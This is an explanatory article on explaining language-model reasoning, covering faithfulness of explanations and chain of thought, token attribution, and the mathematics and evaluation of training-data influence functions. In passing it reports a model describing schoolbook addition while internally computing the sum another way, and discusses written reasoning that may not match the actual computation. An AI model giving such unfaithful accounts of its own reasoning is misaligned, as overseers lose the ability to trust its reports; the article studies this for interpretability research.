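# Explaining language-model reasoning through training-data influence and the layer-wise contributions of tokens

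## What would count as a faithful account of a model's reasoning?

Two families of methods try to explain why a language model reasoned as it did. Training data attribution scores each training text by how much more or less likely it made the model's output. Token attribution scores how much each token matters in the text the model is processing, sometimes separately at each layer. Researchers have used both kinds of scores as evidence about reasoning. Whether this is justified depends on what an account of reasoning has to get right, which in turn depends on how these models work.

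### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It reads the text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, or single characters such as digits and brackets. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software running the model then picks one, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again.

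A language model passes its input through a stack of layers to produce a prediction. Each token enters as a list of numbers, called its internal representation, and every layer in turn adjusts that list. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the two kinds of component that make these adjustments. Attention moves information between token positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes information within each position. The numbers these components produce on a particular input are called activations. Weights are the numbers that determine how the components behave. A large model has billions of them, and they stay the same from one input to the next.

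Training sets a model's weights. The model predicts each next token of a text, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong the prediction was. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. If that token is 21 and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; at 0.9 it is about 0.11. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training adjusts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over a very large body of text (pretraining), then usually over a smaller set of chosen examples (fine-tuning). Developers therefore do not choose how a model subtracts or multiplies. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that models learn their own strategies during training, and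 that these strategies start out unreadable even to the developers.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. Asking a model to think step by step is often enough to produce one. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. It writes the chain the same way it writes any other text, one token at a time, and each token becomes input for everything after it. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) remark in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that this blurs the usual line between input and output.

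### One small problem

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked Command R 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Cohere, to calculate (7 - 4) * 7 and to think step by step. The model calculated 7 - 4 = 3, then 3 * 7 = 21, and answered 21. Someone who asks why it answered 21 could mean at least three things.

Someone who asks how a model solved an arithmetic problem could be asking which training data made it able to do so. Ruis and colleagues studied this question with influence functions, which estimate how an output would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. The ability might come from a worksheet with the same problem, from two unrelated documents, one containing 7 - 4 = 3 and the other 3 * 7 = 21 (the study counted such a pair as containing the answer), or from many texts that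 work through arithmetic on other numbers.

People who ask for a model's reasoning could mean the computation that produced its output, which depends on the weights and activations at the moment of use. When the model has written "7 - 4 =" and 3 comes next, the layers have turned those tokens into a high probability for 3, but the written text doesn't show how. A model can also compute an intermediate result without writing it down. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, on the line "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==". The model completed it with 27 straight away, and the researchers found a 9 inside the network as an intermediate step. Command R 7B might likewise have had 21 in some internal form before it wrote any working, so we can't assume that it did the multiplication only after writing the 3.

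Or they could be asking what steps the written reasoning contains. Anyone can see from the text that the steps are to subtract and then multiply. It is harder to tell how those steps relate to the model's computation. The computation could largely match them, since the written 3 is part of the input by the time the model multiplies, but it could also differ.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, point out that any particular output is consistent with many pathways, from simple memorisation to creative problem solving. Likewise, finding worked sums in the training data does not show which procedure the network learned from them. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model's written explanation might not match its computation because the model learns to explain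 sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to do them through whatever weight changes reduced the loss.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) insists on separating plausibility from faithfulness, which many researchers had blurred together. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) illustrates the difference with two extremes. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but nobody would understand the model better for reading it. People's accounts of how they would solve the problem themselves, presented as an explanation of the model, would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with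 the model.

It is easy to give a plausible but unfaithful explanation of how a model solves a small arithmetic problem. Suppose Command R 7B had seen (7 - 4) * 7 so often that its weights linked the expression directly to 21, and that this link alone produced the answer, whatever intermediate steps the model wrote. (This example is invented. Ruis and colleagues studied the training data and did not trace the network's computation.) Someone might explain the answer by saying that the model worked out the bracket, got 3, and multiplied by 7. The arithmetic is correct, but the explanation is false because the 3 did nothing to produce the 21. Anyone who believed it would expect the model to solve (8 - 3) * 6 just as well, which it might not.

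Something similar happened when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Lindsey and colleagues found one pathway that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that fixed its last digit, using a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This shows that a model can misdescribe its own arithmetic, but because the explanation came after the answer, it leaves open whether a chain of thought written beforehand affects the answer.

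Asking people to judge an explanation cannot establish whether it is faithful, because their judgments measure how plausible it seems. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not need one. Comparing the explanation with the correct answer does not help either, since a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should show the mistake. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the highlighted content words and would make better decisions, though none of the highlights would reflect what the model did. The danger is greatest when someone acts on the explanation itself. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending along with a convincing but false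 account of how the model made it.

The field still lacks an agreed formal definition of faithfulness. A recent proposal comes from Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*: a faithful explanation names every factor that mattered causally to the output and gets right how those factors worked together. It need not mention every internal operation. They break this down into four requirements:

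- The stated steps should be causally relevant, so that altering one can alter the conclusion.
- The conclusion should depend on those steps and not on something unmentioned, such as a hint in the prompt.
- The explanation should be complete, in that it leaves out no critical cause.
- The reasoning should be sound by normal standards of logic.

The soundness requirement fits poorly with the others. Barez and colleagues concede that it is not strict, because a model can itself reason badly, but they still count it among the jointly necessary conditions. It seems better to drop it, since an account can accurately describe a bad inference.

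Even if soundness is not required, few explanations will be completely faithful. Any explanation shorter than the model loses information, so it will be wrong on some inputs, and Jacovi and Goldberg thought it unproductive to keep collecting counterexamples. They proposed judging faithfulness by degree, by asking whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model and task, and perhaps only for a particular kind of input.

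### How to test for it

With human judgement ruled out, researchers mostly rely on three tests.

One way to check an account of a model's reasoning is to delete a document from the training data, retrain, and compare the two models. This comes close to defining the right answer to the question of which training data made the model able to do the sum. Ruis and colleagues describe exact influence this way, but note that retraining takes too much compute for any interesting number of documents. In a smaller version of the test, they removed documents from a 7B model's fine-tuning data according to their influence scores and retrained. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random.

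Even with unlimited compute, however, deleting documents one at a time can miss influence that several documents share. If ten copies of a worksheet taught the model a calculation, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though removing all ten would make the model fail. Retraining also reveals little about how the original model computes its answer, because it produces a different model to study. If the new model fails at (7 - 4) * 7, we learn that the worksheet mattered, but not what the original model did with the 7 and the 4.

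To test a claim about the computation, one can keep the weights fixed and change the input or an internal activation. The same method can check written reasoning against the computation. In the small problem, one could let the model write as far as "7 - 4 =", insert a 5 where it would have put 3, and let it continue. If it ends with 35, the written number feeds the multiplication. If it ends with 21, the model reached the answer by some other route, perhaps by going back to the prompt. That result still wouldn't show that the 3 plays no part in the ordinary run. Barez and colleagues discuss evidence that networks contain redundant pathways, so that when an experimenter blocks one, another takes over. The backup route may therefore be active only because of the edit.

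Intervening on activations can provide stronger evidence. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. When they suppressed the internal activity representing Texas and added activity representing California, the answer became Sacramento. Almost any crude damage can stop a model from answering Austin, but the change to Sacramento is hard to explain unless the model was using a state as an intermediate step.

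A weakness of all such edits is that they can produce inputs unlike anything the model saw in training. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed up to 90 per cent of the input features and retrained image classifiers, which still performed reasonably well. So when earlier studies deleted "important" features without retraining and saw performance collapse, part of the collapse may have come from how unfamiliar the altered images were. The problem is probably worse for text, since removing a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical.

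Researchers can also compare an explanation with a mechanism they already know, usually because they built it in. Lyu and colleagues describe one recipe. Take film reviews, shuffle the labels so that nothing in the text predicts them, and then plant a cue: every article becomes "the" in reviews with a positive label and "a" in the others. A model that beats chance on these reviews must be using the articles, so a method that scores tokens had better point to the articles. This bears on the computation, though at one remove, because it tests the method and not any particular explanation of a natural case. A method can pass on planted cues and fail on real reasoning. (One could do the same for the training data by planting documents that teach a fact found nowhere else.)

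### Scores and steps

Most methods in both families produce attributions. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines an attribution as a function that, for a given output, assigns a score to each input feature, training example or network component. An account of a process would also give the order of the steps and explain what each one does.

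The small problem shows that different computations can produce the same list of scores. It has the form (a - b) * c, with a = 7, b = 4 and c = 7. The slope of the result is c with respect to a, -c with respect to b, and a - b with respect to c, which gives 7, -7 and 3. A second calculator could multiply out the bracket first and compute ac - bc, or 49 - 28. It gets the same answer, 21, and the same slopes, because it computes the same function. Any score that depends only on how the output responds to the input will therefore be identical for the two calculators. Telling them apart requires inspecting or changing the intermediate values, which are 3 in the first calculator and 49 and 28 in the second. A language model outputs probabilities instead of sums, but the same is true of any two networks that respond identically to every input.

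Some researchers think that two models with the same outputs for all inputs should get the same explanation. Lyu and colleagues disagree, and give sorting as a counterexample. Different sorting algorithms return the same list by quite different means, and it would be odd to explain them all alike. Lyu and colleagues seem to be right when the question is about reasoning, because someone asking that question wants to know how the procedures differ.

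Scores for each layer do measure something inside the network, and layers come in an order. *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (Zhang, Hu and Wang, 2025) computes the self-influence of tokens (roughly, the influence score of a token on itself) at successive layers of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and infers the model's "thought process" from how the scores change. But the scores give only an order, not the operations the model performs. Suppose the 4 in (7 - 4) * 7 scored high in an early layer and the final 7 in a late one. That would fit a model that subtracts and then multiplies, but also many models that work differently. Identifying the steps requires proposing what each layer computes and then intervening to test the proposal, as with Texas and California.

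Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic estimated that analysing a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human labour.

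## How is an output traced back to training examples?

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if it were retrained without a given training example, using only the already trained model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to study how much a single observation affects an estimate, and machine-learning researchers began using them in 2017. The method considers a small change in an example's weight because this is easier to analyze with calculus than deletion.

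### Deriving the formula

Write θ for the model's weights, L(z, θ) for the loss on a training example z, and J(θ) for the average loss over all N examples. Suppose training finds the weights θ₀ that make J as small as possible. Grosse and colleagues then give z some extra weight ε, so that training minimises

J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

and ends at a slightly different optimum, θ(ε). Setting ε to 1/N adds a second copy of z, and setting it to −1/N removes z.

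At an optimum the gradient is zero, because otherwise a small step would lower the loss further. So for every ε,

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Now differentiate with respect to ε and set ε to 0. The first term changes only because the optimum moves, and it contributes H dθ/dε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. The other term contributes ∇L(z, θ₀), plus a piece that still has ε in front of it and so vanishes. The total must stay at zero, which gives

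dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

This says how the weights move. Usually the interest is in something the model does, f(θ), such as the log-probability it gives to an answer. By the chain rule, f changes at the rate

df/dε = −∇f(θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

which is the influence score of z on f. Multiplying it by −1/N estimates the effect of removing z.

The negative training gradient, −∇L(z, θ₀), gives the direction in which z pulls the weights. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into movement. Where the loss curves steeply, moving a weight would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the data, so z hardly shifts it, but where the loss is nearly flat, the same pull moves the weight much further. For example, if two weights that don't interact each feel a pull of 1, and the curvatures are 10 and 0.1, they move at rates of 0.1 and 10. The query gradient, ∇f(θ₀), measures how much moving each weight changes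 the output. A document can therefore shift some weights a great deal and still score zero on a query that doesn't depend on them.

With this sign convention, a positive score means that more of z would raise f. Other papers use different conventions. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) measures how removing an example changes the loss on the query, so its formula has no minus sign, but a high score still marks a helpful example.

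### A worked example

A simple model might have a single weight θ, which it predicts for every input, and be trained on 2, 4 and 9 with loss ½(θ − z)² on each example z. The average loss is lowest at the mean, θ = 5. There, the gradient of the loss on the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, and the second derivative of the average loss is 1. Adding ε times the loss on the 9 to the average loss therefore changes the optimal θ at a rate of dθ/dε = 4. Removing the 9 corresponds to ε = −1/3, so the estimated change in θ is −1.33. The actual change is −2, because the mean of 2 and 4 is 3.

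The estimate is too low because the formula uses the curvature from before the removal, and the 9 contributed a third of it. Without the 9, the curvature is 2/3, and dividing the pull of 1.33 by 2/3 gives 2. The change in curvature matters less as the data grows, which one can check by training on ten or a hundred copies of each number and removing a single 9.

| Training examples | Predicted change | True change |
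|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.333 | −2.000 |
| 30 | −0.1333 | −0.1379 |
| 300 | −0.01333 | −0.01338 |

In this model the estimate is always too small by one part in N, which is negligible for a corpus with millions of documents.

Suppose the query is a 6 and the model's predictions have a bell-shaped error, so that the log-probability of a 6 is −½(θ − 6)² plus a constant. Its gradient at θ = 5 is 1, so the influence scores on this query are 4 for the 9, −1 for the 4 and −3 for the 2. The 9 made a 6 more likely and the 4 made it less likely, although 4 is closer to 6. Influence depends on the direction in which an example moves θ from its current value, so a search for examples similar to the query would have wrongly favored the 4 over the 9.

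*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes the standard method as a local reweighting analysis. It estimates what happens if a training document counts for slightly more or less, which may not predict the effect of rewriting the document.

### Why the derivation fails for neural networks

The derivation assumes that a single setting of the weights is best. Suppose the small model had two weights, a and b, and predicted their sum. Every pair adding up to 5 would be an optimum. The loss would be flat along the line of these pairs, so H would have no inverse and the formula would be undefined. Large networks have many such flat directions.

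The formula also assumes that training reached the optimum. Developers usually stop sooner, to save computation and to avoid fitting quirks of the training data. The gradient is then not zero, so the derivation starts from a false equation. The loss can also curve downwards in some directions, and there the formula gets the sign wrong, predicting that extra weight on an example would make the model worse at that example.

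Practitioners patch the formula in two places. They replace H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian G, which treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its weights and, for the usual losses, never curves downwards. They also add a small positive number λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction, so that no direction is flat. With θₛ for the weights at which training stopped, and I for the identity matrix, the score becomes

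−∇f(θₛ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θₛ)

This always has a value, but it is no longer obvious what it estimates.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the difference between this score and real retraining into five parts:

- The warm-start gap arises because retraining from scratch can end at a different optimum from retraining that starts at the existing weights. The formula only describes the neighbourhood of the existing weights.
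- The proximity gap comes from damping, which acts as a penalty on moving away from those weights.
- The non-convergence gap appears when training stopped early, because retraining then also trains the model for longer.
- Linearisation error is the cost of following a straight line instead of a curve, as with −1.33 and −2.
- Solver error comes from calculating the inverse only approximately.

The non-convergence gap is arguably a fault in retraining. Suppose training on 2, 4 and 9 stopped when the weight was 4. Removing the 9 and training to the end gives a weight of 3. The fall is only 1 because longer training on all three numbers would have raised the weight to 5. Bae and colleagues regard that rise as a nuisance for anyone who wants to know the effect of the 9.

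They measured all five parts by deleting one training example at a time, 20 for each network, and comparing the networks' outputs. For logistic regression, which has a unique optimum, every part was small. For neural networks, the first three parts were the largest. In a two-layer transformer (the architecture behind current language models), the largest part was the non-convergence gap.

Those three gaps disappear if one compares the formula with a different target, which Bae and colleagues named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the θ that minimises

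(1/N) Σ D(h(θ, xᵢ), h(θₛ, xᵢ)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

Here h(θ, xᵢ) stands for the network's outputs on training input xᵢ, and D is the Bregman divergence, a measure of how far the new outputs y have moved from the old outputs yₛ. If ℓ is the loss as a function of the outputs, then

D(y, yₛ) = ℓ(y) − ℓ(yₛ) − ∇ℓ(yₛ)ᵀ(y − yₛ)

which is zero when the outputs are the same and, for the usual losses, never negative. In plain terms, the PBRF starts from the finished model and changes how much z counts, while holding the predictions on the training data near their old values and the weights near their old positions. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, the first term amounts to training the model on its own predictions in place of the true labels. The existing weights are therefore optimal from the outset, however early training stopped, and the derivation goes through.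 *Steering by Influence* (2026) accordingly treats the damped formula as the exact influence for this new target.

In practice, the formula's predictions matched the PBRF well, though unevenly. On a small network for recognising handwritten digits, their correlation was 0.98 with the PBRF, but only 0.22 with retraining from the existing weights and −0.55 with retraining from scratch. On another network, LeNet, the correlation with the PBRF was 0.93, but the correlation between the rankings was only 0.52. The approximation also got worse when the researchers removed more examples at once.

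Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question. That answer may be just as useful for finding mislabelled examples, but it is less useful for explaining reasoning. Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits, because the PBRF stays close to the final weights. Suppose a thousand arithmetic documents led a network to develop a procedure for subtraction early in training. The PBRF describes how the finished network, which already has the procedure, would respond to giving one document slightly more or less weight, not how the network developed the procedure.

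### Cutting the cost

A model with 52 billion parameters has a Hessian with about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. But the formula needs only the product of the inverse Hessian and one vector, the query gradient. Researchers calculate that product once per query and then multiply it by the gradient of each training document. Both steps take a lot of computation, which had limited influence functions to models with at most hundreds of millions of parameters, according to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023).

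Older work computed the product with iterative solvers, which repeatedly correct an estimate. For example, a solver can divide 1 by a curvature of 0.5 without using division. It starts at 1 and repeatedly replaces the current value r with 1 + (1 − 0.5)r, giving 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. LiSSA does the same with the whole matrix, using small batches of data. Each round requires at least as much computation as a gradient, and an accurate answer often takes thousands of rounds.

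K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the matrix in a form that is easy to invert. It ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own block and a score can be divided among layers. Within a layer, the gradient for a weight at one token position is the product of the input activation and the output gradient. K-FAC treats these as statistically independent, so it can approximate the block with two small matrices, one for the activations and one for the output gradients. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, which has four million weights, the full block would have 16 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have 17 million in total.

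K-FAC's independence assumption is crude, so EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each of them separately. Damping then only requires adding λ to each measured curvature. Grosse and colleagues fitted EK-FAC once per model and reused it for every query. Measured against the PBRF, its estimates were about as accurate as LiSSA's, and they took far less time to compute. Sindlinger and colleagues later left the eigenvalue correction out of their comparison because, in their experience, it did not clearly improve attribution.

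Grosse and colleagues applied the method only to MLP weights and treated the attention weights as fixed. MLP weights make up most of a model's parameters, but a chain of thought relies on attention whenever a later step uses an earlier result. The method could therefore underestimate the influence of documents that mainly taught the model which earlier tokens to attend to.

The remaining difficulty was computing the training gradients. Doing this for a whole pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining itself, in the millions of dollars, and a naive search would repeat it for every query. As one remedy, Grosse and colleagues filtered by keywords first, then scored only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive tokens with the query. This takes far less computation, but it discards the documents that would be most interesting for a study of reasoning, those that work through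 a similar problem in different words.

Their other remedy was query batching. A training document's gradient doesn't depend on the query, so one pass over the documents can serve many queries, provided the query gradients fit in memory. They compressed each query gradient to a rank-32 approximation, with negligible error, and could then hold hundreds in memory at once. With these methods they studied models of 810 million to 52 billion parameters, though they still searched only a fraction of the pretraining data.

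More recent work stores compressed training gradients so that they don't have to be recomputed for each query. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) report that a single uncompressed gradient from an eight-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes. They keep only the most informative directions and store just the sign of each, which takes one bit. On OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, their method used less than 16 kilobytes per example and gave results competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much storage. For these larger models, they measured quality by agreement with uncompressed EK-FAC scores, so any errors in EK-FAC carry over to the compressed scores.

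### Leaving out the curvature, or following the training run

The alternative that needs the least compute drops the Hessian and multiplies the two gradients directly. This doesn't change the result in the example with 2, 4 and 9, because the curvature there is 1. In a real network, a few weights with consistently large gradients can dominate the result, and so can documents with large gradients overall. TracIn, a well-known method of this type, adds up the products over several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

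*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, which restores a rough correction for curvature. It divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's typical size, which the training software has already recorded. A random projection then shrinks the gradient to 65,536 numbers. Next, a matrix reduces the weight of directions common to many examples, including those that merely reflect the question's template. Finally, TrackStar rescales every gradient to length 1, so the score measures only how closely two gradients' directions agree. These steps let Chang and colleagues search all 160 billion tokens of an eight-billion-parameter model's pretraining corpus without filtering.

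*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses a similar rescaling with EK-FAC to stop sentences with large gradients from dominating. After rescaling, a document that moves the weights a lot can get the same score as one that barely moves them. The ranking may be more informative, but the score no longer estimates how much the output would change.

All these scores ignore the order of the training data. Unrolled differentiation follows the training run step by step. If an example changes the weights at one step, each later step multiplies that change by (I − ηH), where η is the learning rate (the step size) and H is the Hessian at that step. At a learning rate of 0.1, about half a per cent of a change remains after 50 steps in a direction with curvature 1, while 95 per cent remains in a direction with curvature 0.01. The method doesn't assume that training finished, and it can distinguish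 a document seen early from one seen late. But the exact calculation traditionally required storing the weights from every step.

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOURCE, which approximates unrolling with less compute by dividing the training run into segments and treating gradients and curvature as roughly constant within each. Bae, Lin and colleagues used six checkpoints, which takes about six times as much compute as ordinary influence functions, and tested the method on models up to GPT-2. Unlike the ordinary formula, SOURCE can separate stages of training, such as pretraining and fine-tuning. With only one segment, it roughly reduces to the damped influence formula with λ = 1/(ηK), where η is the learning rate and K is the number of training steps. Stronger damping therefore corresponds to shorter training,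 in which the weights have less time to drift along flat directions.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation when training runs long enough, without requiring a single optimum. They also stress that training is random, so the same data can produce a different model if the starting point or the order of the examples changes. In one of their small regression problems, removing a certain data point hardly changed the average prediction but made retrained models disagree much more with one another, so a score based on the average would have missed that point's importance.

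Averages over models that were never trained are less useful for explaining an answer from one particular model. MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, then differentiates exactly through the whole training run. They tested it on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model that they fine-tuned on instructions. When they dropped a random 1 per cent of the data, its predictions correlated at 0.97 with the results of actual retraining. But each query takes three to five times as much compute as the training run. Training must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in how much each example is weighted cause only small changes in the derivative. One workaround is to start from a partly trained model, but then MAGIC can't measure the influence of the data used before that point.

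In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed for large sets of queries. One backward pass through training can score a weighted mixture of queries, so they estimate the scores for each query from a few well-chosen mixtures. Their largest language model had 92 million parameters. For pretraining large models, researchers still rely on the approximations that use only the finished weights.

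### What the score is a score of

The function f must have a useful gradient. Grosse and colleagues use the log-probability of a fixed completion given a prompt. For the small arithmetic problem, f would be the log-probability of the exact text in which Command R 7B calculated 3, then 21. A positive score means that giving a document more weight would make this text more likely.

Neither accuracy nor the model's decision works as f, because both stay constant as the weights change slightly and then jump when the answer flips. Suppose a model picks the likelier of two answers. A document that raises the chosen answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.95 changes its log-probability by 0.054 but doesn't change the choice. One that lowers that probability from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the log-probability by only 0.040 but reverses the choice. Ranking documents by their influence on log-probability therefore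 doesn't rank them by their importance to the decision.

Sindlinger and colleagues come closer to explaining the model's choice by comparing two outputs. They subtract a document's influence on "The boy hurt herself" from its influence on the correct sentence, "The boy hurt himself". This mostly cancels out the document's general influence on sentences about boys and injuries. One could compare 21 with a wrong answer in the same way, though the result would still be a change in relative probability.

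The score for a long completion also covers every token, including the wording. A document that makes the model more likely to open with "First, let's work out the bracket" can score well without teaching it any arithmetic. Cross-entropy may make this worse. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, point out that its gradient for a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. At p = 0.99, the token contributes a hundredth of what it would without the factor. The model is probably surest of the numbers in an easy sum, so a score for the whole solution could mostly reflect phrasing.

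Yu and colleagues tried another loss, the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), whose gradient lacks this factor. They had fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents the model had learned each fact from. In one case, changing the loss moved a source document for the fact from 582nd place out of 1,000 to first. The new loss departs from the derivation, because ordinary training adjusts the weights very little for a token the model already predicts confidently. The new score probably does better because it picks out what the model has already learned, which is what someone looking for the source of a fact wants.

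The model that produced the text can differ from the one used to calculate the influence scores. Grosse and colleagues took some of their queries from a fine-tuned assistant but calculated influence on pretrained models. For those queries, the scores identify documents that made the assistant's words more likely under the pretrained model, but they leave out whatever fine-tuning contributed.

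## Do influence scores predict what changing the training data does?

An influence score predicts how a model's output would change if the training data changed. Anyone with enough computing power can test that prediction by changing the data, retraining the model and comparing the two versions. The results so far suggest that influence scores are fairly good at finding relevant training examples but much worse at predicting the effect of deleting them.

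### What to compare the scores with

Leave-one-out retraining, which removes one example and trains the model again, is the most direct test of an influence score. For neural networks, however, the damped influence formula approximates the proximal Bregman response function more closely than the result of leave-one-out retraining.

However, the randomness of training, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues stress, makes the effect of a single example hard to measure. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that removing a document lowers the log-probability of an answer by 0.001, while retraining on identical data typically shifts it by 0.1 in either direction. Getting a standard error half the size of the effect would take about 80,000 training runs with the document and 80,000 without it. Researchers can instead keep the starting weights and the order of the data the same in both runs, but this measures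 the document's effect in only one particular run, which may not be typical.

Leave-one-out retraining also misjudges groups of documents. It gives no credit to any of ten copies of the same worksheet. When a model needs two documents together, such as one containing 7 - 4 = 3 and another containing 3 * 7 = 21, the method gives each credit for the whole answer, because removing either makes the model fail.

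The linear datamodeling score measures how well influence scores predict the effect of removing many training examples at once. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, retrain on each subset, and record each retrained model's output on a query. They also predict each output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in the subset. The score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual outputs, usually averaged over many queries. It is 1 if the predictions put the subsets in the right order and around 0 if they are no better than chance.

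The one-weight model from the previous section, which predicts the mean of its training numbers, can serve as an example. Add a 5 to the training numbers 2, 4 and 9. The mean is still 5, so the influence scores on a 6 are still −3 for the 2, −1 for the 4 and 4 for the 9, and the new 5 scores 0. Suppose the random draw gives these four subsets:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Mean after retraining | Log-probability of a 6 (without the constant) | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
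|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | −4 | 3 | −4.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2, 5 | −3 | 3.5 | −3.125 | 3 | 3 |
| 4, 9 | 3 | 6.5 | −0.125 | 2 | 1 |
| 5, 9 | 4 | 7 | −0.5 | 1 | 2 |

Two of the ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 2, and the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. The scores put the last two subsets in the wrong order because they are computed as if raising the mean always helps, but a mean of 7 overshoots the 6.

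Random subsets only partly solve the problem of groups, because a random half of a corpus leaves out all ten copies of the worksheet only about once in a thousand draws. The test would therefore rarely show the copies' combined effect. A more targeted test, which Ruis and colleagues ran on a small scale, removes examples according to their influence scores and compares the damage with the damage from removing examples at random.

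Retrieval tests take less computation. Researchers use a case where they know which training examples taught the model something, often because they planted them, and check how many the method ranks near the top. This shows whether the method finds the right examples, but not whether its scores predict how much changing the training data would change the model. A method can also pass by finding examples that resemble the query, if the examples that matter happen to resemble it too.

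### Early doubts, and a method that is nearly exact

*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, by Luo, Wang and colleagues, summarises two studies as finding that deleting or upweighting the examples that influence functions select is often little better than doing the same to random examples. The studies are *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, by Li, Zhao and colleagues, and a July 2026 study by Lee, Rosser, Engels and Nanda. Doubts about influence functions in large networks go back at least to 2020, when Basu and colleagues published *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. A later paper by Li, Zhao and colleagues, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), cites it among several studies that found the estimates numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks.

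Perhaps adding up one score per example is simply too crude to predict what a neural network will learn. MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, is good evidence against this, at least for small changes to the data. Let w list how much each training example counts, with every entry equal to 1 in the original run. Ilyas and Engstrom use the gradient of the output with respect to w to predict

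f(w) ≈ f(1) + ∇f(1)ᵀ(w − 1)

where removing an example sets its entry in w to 0. The prediction is still a sum of one score per example. As Chen and colleagues note, the gradient doesn't depend on which examples someone plans to remove, so a single gradient yields predictions for every possible subset.

The correlation of 0.97 with actual retraining on the fine-tuned Gemma model therefore shows that such sums can be very accurate when 1 per cent of the data is removed and the training run is otherwise the same. When ordinary influence functions fail on changes of that size, the more likely causes are a poor estimate of the gradient and the randomness of retraining. But a hundred queries would take as much compute as 300 to 500 training runs, so how well the less accurate estimates perform still matters for pretrained models.

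### Finding the sentences that taught a model grammar

Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to determine which training sentences influence scores should identify. They picked a grammatical phenomenon and trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences that contained it. Each test item was a pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model passed if it gave the grammatical one a higher probability. They kept the pairs that the full-corpus model passed and the filtered-corpus model failed, since the full-corpus model had presumably learned these from the removed sentences. For each pair, they ranked a sample of five million training sentences by influence and counted how many of the top ten were among the removed sentences.

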